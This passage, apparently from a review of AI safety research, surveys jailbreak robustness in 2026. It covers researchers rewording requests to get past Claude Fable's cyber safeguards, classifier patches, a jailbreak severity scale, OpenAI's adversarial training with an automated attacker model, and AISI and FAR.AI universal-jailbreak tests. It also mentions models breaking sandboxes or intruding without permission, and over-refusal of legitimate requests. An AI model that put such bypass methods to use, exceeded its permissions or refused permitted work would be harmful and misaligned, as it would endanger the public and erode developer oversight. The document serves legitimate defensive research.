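In a literal sense, the researchers got around Fable's safeguards, because it refused a request and then gave what amounted to the same help when they reworded it. The exploit demonstration is harder to excuse than the list of flaws, because Anthropic says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits, and it classes exploit development as high-risk in its published categories. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had been "overly confident", and that the government would not have imposed export controls if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

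Anthropic's main evidence for the other reading is a comparison with weaker models. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify the flaws that Fable had identified. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. When Fable's classifiers flagged a request, Opus 4.8 answered instead, so even the fallback model could find these flaws. On this evidence, the outputs in Amazon's report gave an attacker almost no uplift.

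Moussouris reached a similar conclusion after Anthropic showed her the report. She believed she was the only outside expert to have read it, and said the company was not paying her (Willison, 2026, quoting *The Atlantic*). In her view, the report showed ordinary defensive requests and a model that responded as it should. Anthropic described a demonstration of an exploit, while she described scripts that test repairs. These may be the same thing, since a test often has to trigger a flaw to confirm that it has been fixed.

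Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. Their support carries less weight on the technical question because, according to Moussouris, they had not read the Amazon paper. The signatories also asserted that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding flaws and turning them into exploits, but Anthropic says that Mythos 5 does this more effectively than any other model. The narrower claim that other models could do what Fable did in Amazon's tests has better support.

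Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the safeguards used before and after the change and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, government testers thought well of the earlier safeguards, which had prompted the government to act. Only Anthropic's summary of their view is public, and it includes no test results.

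The comparison with weaker models covers only what Fable produced on code whose flaws the researchers already knew about or had planted. Weaker models could find those flaws too, so the exercise could not show whether the same wording would also have led Fable to flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Repeating the technique on code with such flaws could settle this, but Anthropic's published account doesn't describe such a test.

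This gap may explain why the comparison did not persuade the administration. An official told Axios that the government did not regard other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. The government was concerned with the model behind the safeguard, since even a small flaw in the safeguard might have given access to everything that model could do. Anthropic judged the flaw by what it had let through. But the controls are weak evidence for either view, because officials acted within about a day of Amazon's call and during a longer dispute with Anthropic.

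Anthropic's later decisions support the milder reading. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026), also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic permitted ordinary scanning of source code in Claude Opus 5, a less capable model released after Fable's return, but still sent requests for exploits to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's documentation states that the next version of Fable, 5.1, then allowed everyone to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Most of what Amazon had got Fable to do in June was therefore permitted before the end of the year. The exploit demonstration was not, so the claim that the safeguard failed still has some force in that case.

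### What the patch achieved and what it cost

Anthropic developed the new classifier with the government in a little over two weeks. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. In the rest, the company says, the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic has not said how many more.

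Before the patch, Moussouris had written that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would weaken the model for defence. The first claim looks too strong if fixing means stopping the reported technique, but the second was right about the direction of the effect. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* (2026), she adds that the organisations most in need of help will mostly never qualify for Mythos access and so have to accept the weaker model's answers. How much this has slowed them down is unknown, because both sides rely on descriptions of the change instead of measurements.

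The 99% figure applies to one technique in one domain. To find out whether the patch also works against related attacks, Anthropic would have to test it on techniques held out of training, as it did with quick repairs to its earlier weapons classifiers. It has given no such figure for Fable. The extra false positives suggest that Anthropic broadened the classifier more than it improved its accuracy, since a more accurate classifier could have stopped the technique without flagging more ordinary programming. Broadening the classifier may also stop some related attacks, but only by flagging more legitimate requests, and it has no effect on biology or fraud.

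A developer that relies on such patches will eventually block too many legitimate requests. If each new report led to a classifier that wrongly flagged another 0.2% of coding requests, ten reports would bring the total to about 2%, and an eleventh technique might still work. General robustness would require a system that recognises harmful purposes however someone words the request. In much of cybersecurity, no system could do that from the text alone, because an honest request and a malicious one may be identical. Telling them apart requires information about the user, which is why Anthropic expects to relax the high-risk category only when it can better control who has access.

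### A scale for jailbreaks

In June there was no agreed way to rate how serious Amazon's finding was. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It runs from CJS-0 for informational findings to CJS-4 for critical ones, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

An assessor scores a jailbreak on four aspects:

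- **Capability gain**: the uplift it gives an attacker.
- **Breadth**: how many distinct targets, tasks or types of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation**: how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability**: how easily an attacker could obtain the technique in the first place.

The sum of the scores determines a provisional level. Assessors can raise this level but not lower it. They might raise it, for instance, if a fix is unlikely soon or if the jailbreak is dangerous in combination with another. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0, however easy or well known the technique is.

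Uplift has this special role because a jailbreak adds little danger if it only produces what a free tool would. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to Log4Shell before any other tool could find it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

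Breadth counts because an attack usually takes several steps. Someone whose jailbreak works for only one step has to do the rest without the model's help, while a broader jailbreak may work for every step and again on the next victim. A jailbreak that works on only a single vulnerability scores zero for breadth.

By Anthropic's comparison, the Amazon finding would probably score at or near zero for uplift, which would put it at the bottom of the scale. An official worried about what else the technique might unlock could reply that assessors should score the worst thing a jailbreak can produce, not the examples in the first report. The draft partly allows for this by letting assessors raise the level when the calculation seems to underestimate the risk. But it leaves that judgement open, and that judgement was the main point in dispute in June.

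Because the scores are added, a jailbreak that helps only slightly can rank higher on the scale if it is broad, easy and public, as long as its uplift is above zero. That may be reasonable for crimes that thousands of people could commit, but less so for a jailbreak that only saves an expert ten minutes. The scale also measures breadth only within cybersecurity. A jailbreak that worked equally well against cyber and biological safeguards would be strong evidence of a weakness in the model's general robustness, but the second domain would add nothing to its breadth score.

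### From Fable 5.1 to the release pause

Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin than its predecessor because it was more capable in cybersecurity. Its safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, though they were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5. A developer can thus widen the margin and still reduce false positives if the classifier improves or, as here, the developer also removes something from the list of things to block.

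Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that its classifiers block penetration testing, exploit generation and most biology research. Opus 4.8 still answers the flagged cyber requests, while Opus 5 answers those in biology. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer blocked in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. If those two domains accounted for all the blocks, roughly three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were in cybersecurity, although the true share could fall in a wide range because the percentages are rounded.

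Anthropic says that the safeguards of 5.2 are as robust as those of 5.1. Users have clearly benefited from the reduction in blocks, but the claim of equal robustness needs support from attack tests. Block counts cannot support it, because a classifier would block fewer requests whether it had become more precise or more lenient.

Three weeks later, on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The essay proposes legislation on advanced AI and describes steps Anthropic has taken on its own, including a pause in the general release of new frontier models until it can improve its misuse classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei's statement that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

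Amodei does not name a domain in that passage, so the weakness could be in cybersecurity, biology or both. In June, Anthropic had dealt with imperfect classifiers by releasing the model and blocking far more than it needed to. By November it was no longer willing to do that with its next models, so it held them back from the public. The classifiers cover only a few subjects, but their weaknesses now delay new models for every user, including people who don't work on those subjects.

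## GPT-6 Astra: training for robustness across several kinds of harm

Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5 were classifiers outside the model, so each new harm domain needed more classifiers. A developer can also train the model itself to resist jailbreaks, which could in principle help on any subject. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is the main public example of a company doing this training on a large scale while keeping its domain classifiers.

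Worries about cyberattacks drove much of the work. On 7 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability in Astra. At that level, a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human guidance. By September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was its first model to reach that level. It rated Astra one level lower, at "High", in biology and chemistry. OpenAI had mainly strengthened the classifiers around the model for GPT-5.6, but for Astra it put more effort into the model's own refusals and delayed parts of the development and release while it did so.

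### Training against an automated attacker

In adversarial training, a developer attacks a model during training and rewards it for resisting. People can write good attacks, but only slowly, and a model trained on a small set tends to learn to resist only those attacks. OpenAI therefore trained a second model, GPT-Red, to do the attacking. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes how the attacker and defender train together.

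GPT-Red receives a goal, tries messages on a defending model, reads the responses and revises its approach. It earns a reward if its final attempt succeeds. The defender earns a reward for resisting and for completing any legitimate task it has, since it could otherwise succeed by refusing everything. Both models then update, so as the defender closes one weakness, GPT-Red has to find another. With only one defender, GPT-Red tended to settle on a narrow style of attack, so the researchers trained it against many defenders with different weaknesses. The run used about as much computing power as OpenAI's largest runs of this type for its commercial models.

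Most of this effort went into prompt injection, in which someone tries to override a model's instructions, often by hiding new ones in a web page or email that the model reads. GPT-Red also trained on jailbreaks, though Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that it did so less. The jailbreak subjects included self-harm, illicit advice, cyberattacks, biology and chemistry.

GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained with GPT-Red's help, shows the effect of that imbalance. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the flagship version, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed against only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. When OpenAI later compared the same model with Astra, it refused just 5.8% of jailbreak prompts about high-risk biology, fewer than the older GPT-5.5 did. The test was hard for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol because the attackers had written the prompts to beat earlier GPT models. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol's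 strong resistance to direct prompt injections did not extend to these biology jailbreaks.

### Results in biology, violence and cybersecurity

OpenAI ran Astra's main jailbreak tests with its production classifiers switched off, so the results measure the model alone. The first test used fixed sets of prompts in five categories, probably with a few hundred prompts in each, judging by the widths of the confidence intervals. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are cheaper models that OpenAI added to the family later in September.

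| Share of jailbreak prompts refused | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra (95% interval) | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% (95.6–98.7) | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% (96.8–99.5) | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% (92.5–96.8) | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% (96.9–99.5) | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% (88.4–94.4) | 79.8% | 87.5% |

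Before the launch, OpenAI publicised the cybersecurity result, 91.5% against 59%. This is the smallest improvement in the table and Astra's lowest score, in the domain where OpenAI considers the model most dangerous. Unsafe answers fell about fivefold in cybersecurity and about fiftyfold in severe biology. Each category had its own prompts, so the cybersecurity prompts may have been harder. Refusals may also be harder to train in cybersecurity, where many harmful requests resemble ordinary work.

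A fixed prompt gives the attacker one try and no chance to adapt. In OpenAI's second test, attackers held a conversation with the model, read its answers and changed tactics over several turns. The scoring was strict. With a budget of n attempts, the model passed only if it avoided unsafe help in all n. Small failure rates add up quickly under this rule. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker with ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time:

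1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

At Astra's 1.8% failure rate for severe biology, the figure would be about 17%. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from each failure and some requests are much easier to protect than others. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models on this test, but it published only a graph without percentages.

Astra also resisted prompt injection better than GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's own tests of instructions hidden in outside material, it resisted 99.79% of attacks, compared with 96.23% for Sol. On a harder benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts per scenario succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of cases against Astra and 27.0% against Sol.

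### New attackers, but perhaps no new harm domains

Half of the fixed prompts came from an attacker not used in training. OpenAI does not report separate results for that half, but the totals set a lower limit on Astra's refusal rate there. Even if all of Astra's failures came from that half, making its failure rate there twice the overall rate, it would still have refused at least 83% of the unfamiliar attacker's cyber prompts and more than 94% of its biology prompts. Astra had therefore learned more than patterns specific to the attackers it trained against. The multi-turn test also used new attackers, which OpenAI describes as "quite different" from those used in training.

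This is good evidence that the robustness generalises to new attacks, but much weaker evidence that it generalises to new harm domains, because OpenAI does not say whether its training left out any of the subjects it tested. The training certainly covered biology and cybersecurity, since the company describes improving its robustness training for both.

Astra refused 98.3% of the severe prompts about violence, even though violence is not among the three domains that OpenAI tracks for catastrophic risk. One explanation is that Astra learned to recognise disguised requests in general. Another is that the jailbreak training included violent requests too. OpenAI already tests its models' ordinary safety behaviour on violence, and the "illicit advice" that GPT-Red practised eliciting may well overlap with it. The published results are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, but they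 are evidence against the fear that hardening a model in biology and cybersecurity must leave it vulnerable on other subjects, at least for violence.

OpenAI could test whether robustness carries over between harm domains by leaving one domain out of the robustness training and then attacking the model there. It has already done something similar with types of task. For GPT-5.6, Wallace and colleagues kept out of training one dataset from each type of task, all of agentic coding (in which a model writes and runs software largely on its own), and the strongest attacks. Resistance on this held-out material rose above 50% in every case and reached 89% in the best. But these tests measured resistance to prompt injection in unfamiliar settings, such as coding tasks, rather than in unfamiliar harm domains. They don't show whether resistance carries over from pathogens to, say, extortion. Experiments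 on transfer between domains are meant to test that more directly.

### The effect on harmless requests

Refusing more jailbreaks is an improvement only if the model still answers harmless requests. In OpenAI's own biology tests, the rate of unsafe answers to the most severe requests fell from 5.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.2% for Astra, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.1% to 2.2%.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, found a larger increase in false positives when it tested Astra with safeguards in place. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 4.7%, while refusals of requests that SecureBio thought the model should refuse rose from 66.2% to 82.9%. The test covered the model and its safeguards together, so some of the extra false positives may come from the safeguards rather than the training. OpenAI reports that, across a broader mix of subjects,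 Astra is both safer and less likely to refuse harmless requests than its predecessor, which suggests that the extra false positives are concentrated near the listed domains.

On cyber, Astra resisted jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol but behaved slightly less safely in conversations drawn from real use, scoring 0.970 against 0.983 on a scale from 0 to 1. It scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the more realistic of two sets of simulated tasks, where it had to act as well as answer. Refusal rates alone can also mislead. GPT-6 Luna beat the larger GPT-6 Sol on cyber jailbreaks, but OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse, even when requests are legitimate.

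### What the biology and cyber safeguards share

Astra's classifiers remain domain-scoped. OpenAI uses the same general design for both domains it protects with classifiers, but the content differs between them.

| Layer | Shared design | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat scenarios | Identify where a model would give an attacker the most help | Three unpublished scenarios, each with a different pathogen and type of attacker | A self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a major intrusion into financial systems |
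| Refusal training | Adversarial training against jailbreaks | Examples built from threat scenarios | Simulated tasks that also teach the model to act safely |
| System monitors | A topical classifier, then a reasoning model that applies a threat taxonomy | Extra limits on help with dual-use laboratory work | Extra limits on large-scale searches for flaws and on combining exploits |
| Vetted access | Looser limits for verified users, with monitoring still on | Life-science organisations | Security organisations and individual professionals |

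The threat scenarios explain many of the differences. In biology, OpenAI assumes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so it worries less about a single answer that gets past one layer. In cybersecurity, an attacker can assemble a harmful operation from steps that each look acceptable, spread over several sessions or accounts. OpenAI therefore assesses whole operations and campaigns. It also has to consider that Astra itself might break into a system without permission, with no malicious user involved.

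In both domains, OpenAI also uses detectors that read Astra's internal activations during higher-risk uses. If a detector signals that harmful content may follow, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI trains and tunes the detectors separately for each one.

OpenAI trains the biology refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two layers miss different attacks. Suppose a model stops 91.5% of jailbreaks and a monitor would stop 85% on its own. If their mistakes are independent, about 1.3% of attacks get past both (8.5% × 15%). If the same disguises fool both, as many as 8.5% could get through, in which case the monitor would add nothing.

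OpenAI also had attackers test the complete system in biology and cybersecurity. Jailbreaks known from earlier cyber testing no longer produced working exploits on OpenAI's benchmark. Automated searches found new jailbreaks that obtained help with exploit development, and the company then addressed them. In one part of this effort, running the model under attack alone took an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours. Four outside firms, which could see which layer had blocked each attempt, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. Those criteria require an attack to unlock forbidden behaviour without ruining the model's ability to do the task. The published tests of the complete system include no comparable campaign for violence or fraud.

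### Refusals that depend on the account

The dispute over Fable 5 showed that the text of a cyber request often cannot reveal whether the user is honest. OpenAI partly addresses this by training Astra to follow a second, stricter refusal boundary, which OpenAI can switch on for accounts it considers higher risk. In cybersecurity, this boundary rules out most of the dual-use help that the standard policy allows. OpenAI also lets its monitors examine more context for these accounts, so that they can detect harmful patterns that no single exchange reveals. Biology has a stricter boundary too, and Astra scored 0.977 for safe answers with it switched on.

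Account-level enforcement lets a developer refuse more requests from a few suspicious accounts without refusing more from everyone. But the developer must first notice that an account is suspicious. A patient attacker may open a new account or divide the work among several, which OpenAI includes in its threat model. An honest security researcher whose work triggers the monitors may be put behind the stricter boundary by mistake. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement a coarse tool in a dual-use field. A company that builds a product on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of its users, so that one person's behaviour need not lead to restrictions on all of them.

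Astra's refusals also depend on the user's account for harms other than catastrophic risks. For users whom OpenAI knows or predicts to be under 18, Astra applies stricter limits on subjects such as eating disorders, sexual content and dangerous challenges. It did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of OpenAI's teen safety tests. OpenAI can therefore apply the same method to different kinds of harm, though it has to set the stricter limits subject by subject.

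### Vetted access for defenders

OpenAI relaxes Astra's restrictions for some users. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the general release can review code for security and repair flaws, but refuses requests such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that a flaw can be used in an attack. OpenAI planned to offer more advanced help to a small group of testers before widening access through Daybreak Blue, part of its programme for verified defenders. Individual members must turn on extra account security, because a stolen account would give an attacker the same privileges.

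OpenAI measured how often Astra completed different kinds of security work with and without this access.

| Type of request | Standard access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Creating proof-of-concept exploits | 2.4% | 92% |
| Cyber red-teaming (authorised attacks to test defences) | 7.4% | 76.9% |

With Daybreak Blue, Astra also completed every task that involved finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities. It still fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of arbitrary cyber tasks, many of which the programme isn't meant to allow. The gap between the columns shows how much Astra's safety in this domain depends on who has access. For exploit work, verified defenders and the public are in effect using different models. In November OpenAI went further with *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a specialised model for finding and confirming exploitable flaws, which security teams can apply to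 use through Daybreak.

None of this helps defenders OpenAI has not verified. The company said before the launch that it expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted. A small organisation with no security staff may never apply for special access. Katie Moussouris had already made this complaint about Anthropic's arrangements.

### What changed with GPT-6.2

OpenAI released the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) with its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. The outline in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a threat model for AI self-improvement in the safeguards section. For GPT-6 Astra, that section had threat models only for biology and chemistry and for cybersecurity. Self-improvement was already on OpenAI's domain list, so the change extends safeguard planning without adding a new domain.

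SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests on several variants of the same underlying model version with different safeguards. With the biology classifiers switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests on one biology benchmark, unlike GPT-6 Astra when it was tested the same way before its own release. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November. The updated variant refused every request on that benchmark.

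Variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so ordinary users would have been protected on this task even without the repair. Those safeguards would also have hidden the problem from anyone who tested only the finished product. On this benchmark, an early version of the successor largely lacked the robustness that OpenAI had trained into the previous model. In biology, a second layer of protection covered the gap and a specialist tester found it. In a harm domain without its own classifier, a similar lapse would leave users less protected and might take longer to notice.

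## Attack tests that compare one model across several kinds of harm

Companies mostly publish attack tests for the harm domains they have worked hardest to protect, so the results say little about how well their models resist attacks in other domains. An outside team can measure the difference by attacking the same model in several domains. The UK AI Security Institute has done this by timing its experts' attacks, and FAR.AI by running one fixed set of attacks against models from four companies. Both found models that were much harder to break in biology than in other domains, but FAR.AI also found two models that withstood its attacks in every domain it tried.

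### Five hours for biology, ten minutes for other harms

The institute's testers pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak, ideally one that gets forbidden answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. They have found a universal jailbreak in every system they have tested. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk about this work, reports that for one model the testers needed about five hours to break the safeguards on a narrow set of biological misuse requests, but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm.

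That is a thirtyfold gap within a single model. The gap between developers was smaller, with recent models taking the testers between about 30 minutes and five hours. In these examples, the subject of the request mattered more than who built the model. Davies named neither the model nor the other kinds of harm, which limits what the comparison can show. The ten-minute result could reflect a weak defence in a listed domain, such as cyberattacks, or how little protection a model may have for unlisted subjects such as fraud.

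The institute compared the biological safeguards of two models released six months apart. A publicly known attack broke the first model's safeguards in ten minutes, while breaking the second's took a new attack and more than seven hours, about 40 times the effort. In Davies's example, the safeguards against other harms were still about as easy to break as the biological ones had been before that improvement.

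The institute attributes the progress to companies adding new kinds of safety training and real-time monitors, and doing more to find and repair universal jailbreaks. Davies recalled that some people had expected models to become hard to jailbreak simply by getting smarter and understanding the situation better. The institute's competition data offer little support for this, because capability and robustness were only weakly linked (an R² of 0.097, or a correlation of about 0.31). More capable models did tend to be somewhat more robust, but not by enough to explain a 40-fold change. The UK AI Security Institute adds that a more capable model can even be easier to attack if the weaker model monitoring it can't follow the conversation.

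A weak link between capability and robustness does not by itself show that investment explains the differences between domains. The institute has published no figures on what companies spent in each domain, so outsiders cannot compare effort with robustness. It bases its explanation on two years of working with developers and seeing which safeguards they added. This is good evidence for biology, where robustness improved after developers added specific safeguards, but weaker evidence about why the other domains lagged.

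Davies called expert time "a pretty rough metric". It depends on who is attacking, what they already know and how lucky they are, and each published figure comes from a single search. The testers' methods also improve from year to year, so a later model that takes the same time to break may be stronger. The difference between five hours and seven therefore means very little, though these factors could not easily produce a thirtyfold gap within one model.

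### Cyber safeguards in 2026

The institute's later tests suggest that cybersecurity is no longer among the harms whose safeguards can be broken in ten minutes. OpenAI reports in its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 that the institute needed six hours of expert work to develop a universal jailbreak for the model's cyber safeguards. The jailbreak produced forbidden content on every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied, including in tasks where the model acted over several turns.

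OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final set-up because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem. The final set-up blocked every serious jailbreak that other outside testers had found and OpenAI had verified. It is unknown whether the institute would have needed more than six hours to find another jailbreak that worked against the final set-up.

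The institute got a similar result with Claude Fable 5 in June. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that the institute made a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws within a few hours, and extended it to multi-step tasks after about two days. In July, the institute kept finding universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, and these seemed to leave the model's offensive skills intact. OpenAI worked to block those specific jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

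These times are much closer to the 2025 figures for biology than to ten minutes. Anthropic and OpenAI both expanded their cyber safeguards in the meantime, so the change fits the view that robustness depends on the effort put into safeguards. The comparison is loose, however, because in the GPT-5.6 tests the institute could read the exact policy wording, the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts in real time. A real attacker would see none of this and would probably take longer.

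### FAR.AI's test in five domains

FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard reports a count of successful attacks and an estimated price instead of expert hours. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI through the companies' paid developer APIs, so the tests covered each company's safeguards outside the model as well as the model's own refusals.

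The researchers wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical requests for information that is dangerous whatever reason the user gives, and two outside experts rated each of these. The other half openly state a harmful aim.

The researchers ran 1,500 attacks against these requests, built from 67 known components, most adapted from public sources. A computer drew 1,000 of the combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. Every attack was fixed in advance, so none adapted to the model's answers.

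To save money, the researchers tried each attack on eight requests from a domain, then on 24 others, and dropped it if it failed on more than half. They tried the remaining attacks on all 72 requests in the domain. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak for that domain if it succeeded on at least 54 of them (75%). An automated evaluator judged whether each answer complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the harmful material the researchers expected. It did not check whether the material was correct, so the results measure resistance to attack, not uplift.

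Because of the 75% threshold, an attack that succeeds on 53 requests adds nothing to a model's total, though it might be enough for someone who needs only a few answers. A model can therefore have a count of zero even if some attacks on it work quite often.

### Two models broke and two held

Timm and colleagues found that 63 of the 1,000 random attacks and 385 of the 500 chosen by the red-teamer were universal in at least one domain against SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. For Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 18 and 231. The researchers found no universal jailbreaks in any domain for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, or the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

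They also estimated what a systematic attacker with FAR.AI's tools would spend to find one universal jailbreak by random search. The estimate is roughly the price of each attempt, times the number of attempts needed to test each attack, times the number of attacks tried before one succeeds. It also accounts for successful attacks that are near-copies of one another.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
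|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

The $14,200 figure is a statistical lower bound, not a measured price. If a share p of all possible attacks were universal, the chance of finding none in 1,000 random draws would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. Finding none therefore suggests that universal jailbreaks of this type are rarer than about one in 330, and the researchers convert that rate into a minimum cost. Because the figure is only a minimum, two models that share it may differ greatly in strength.

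Differences between domains within the same model are also less certain than the table implies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch statement, puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 at $58 in any domain and $24 in cyber, which it calls the model's weakest domain. These lower figures apparently come from dividing the money spent by the number of jailbreaks found. In the more elaborate estimate above, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok 4.5 broke. The order of those four domains changed across the calculations the researchers tried, while the order of the four models stayed the same.

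Biology stands out under either method, since random search found no universal jailbreak there for any of the four models. The scoring may explain part of this. When the researchers compared the evaluator with human judgements on 600 answers, it had missed 33% of the real successes in biology, but only 11% in cyber. If it missed them at those rates in the main test, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 biology requests would score about 48, short of the 54 it needed, while a cyber jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 64. The misses can't be spread that evenly, because an earlier Grok model did have universal jailbreaks in biology. Even so, the scoring probably makes biology look somewhat harder to break than it is.

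The researchers argue that these errors don't affect comparisons between models. That seems right for the large gap between the top two models and the bottom two, but comparisons between domains need more caution.

### What changed between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5

Two versions of Grok show the clearest case of uneven improvement. The researchers tested Grok 4.3 in the week of 29 June and its successor, Grok 4.5, two weeks later. Ten of the 500 expert-chosen attacks were universal in biology for Grok 4.3, and none were for Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. Random search also found more universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 overall.

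The fall in successful biology attacks is unlikely to be due to chance. If the attacks were independent and the two models equally vulnerable, all ten successes would be against the older model only about once in a thousand times. Many of the attacks share components, so the true probability is higher. The same evaluator scored both versions, so its blind spot in biology matters less here than in comparisons between domains.

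The size of the change is harder to judge because the count includes only attacks above a threshold. An attack whose success rate fell from 76% to 74% would leave the count, and so would one that stopped working altogether. The drop from ten to zero could therefore reflect a strong new safeguard or a modest improvement that pushed several attacks just below the threshold.

Grok 4.5's greater robustness in biology did not visibly extend to the other four domains, which were chemical weapons, explosives, nuclear material and cyberattacks. This was true even of chemical weapons, a subject close to biology that companies often list with it. Many of the expert-chosen attacks that succeeded against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were universal in three or more domains. Against Grok 4.5, even those attacks did not work reliably in biology, as one would expect if the company had put an extra barrier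 around that subject alone.

The comparison supports the claim that the protection for biology did not spread to other domains, but it doesn't show that protecting biology weakened safeguards in those domains. A new version of a model differs from the old one in many ways, and a more capable model may give fuller answers that the evaluator is more likely to count as harmful. Timm and colleagues also let Grok 4.5 write longer answers, although the shorter limit had cut off fewer than one in a thousand of the earlier models' responses. They don't report what SpaceXAI changed, so the comparison doesn't establish why the other domains failed to improve.

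### Which requests the companies block outright

A simpler test by the same researchers helps explain these patterns. They sent every request to each model ten times without a jailbreak and recorded how often the company's system blocked it before the model produced any answer. The table averages their results for the technical and the openly harmful requests, and leaves out refusals that the model itself wrote.

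| Share of plain harmful requests blocked before the model answered | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 39% | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| Biological | 82% | 99% | 90% | 100% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | 0% | 11% | 100% |
| Explosives | 0% | 0% | 8% | 100% |
| Cyber | 0% | 0% | 88% | 100% |

All four companies block most plain biology requests, but only Anthropic does the same in every domain. Even in domains where a company blocks few requests, its model rarely complied. Without a jailbreak, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each gave harmful help on only one of the 360 requests in ten tries, and Fable 5 on none. Grok 4.5 did so on 15, all of them technical: seven radiological or nuclear, four about explosives, three cyber and one biological. Ordinary refusal training was therefore nearly enough for plain requests in most models, and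 the differences between domains became large only under attack.

### Investment, easier borders or better all-round defences

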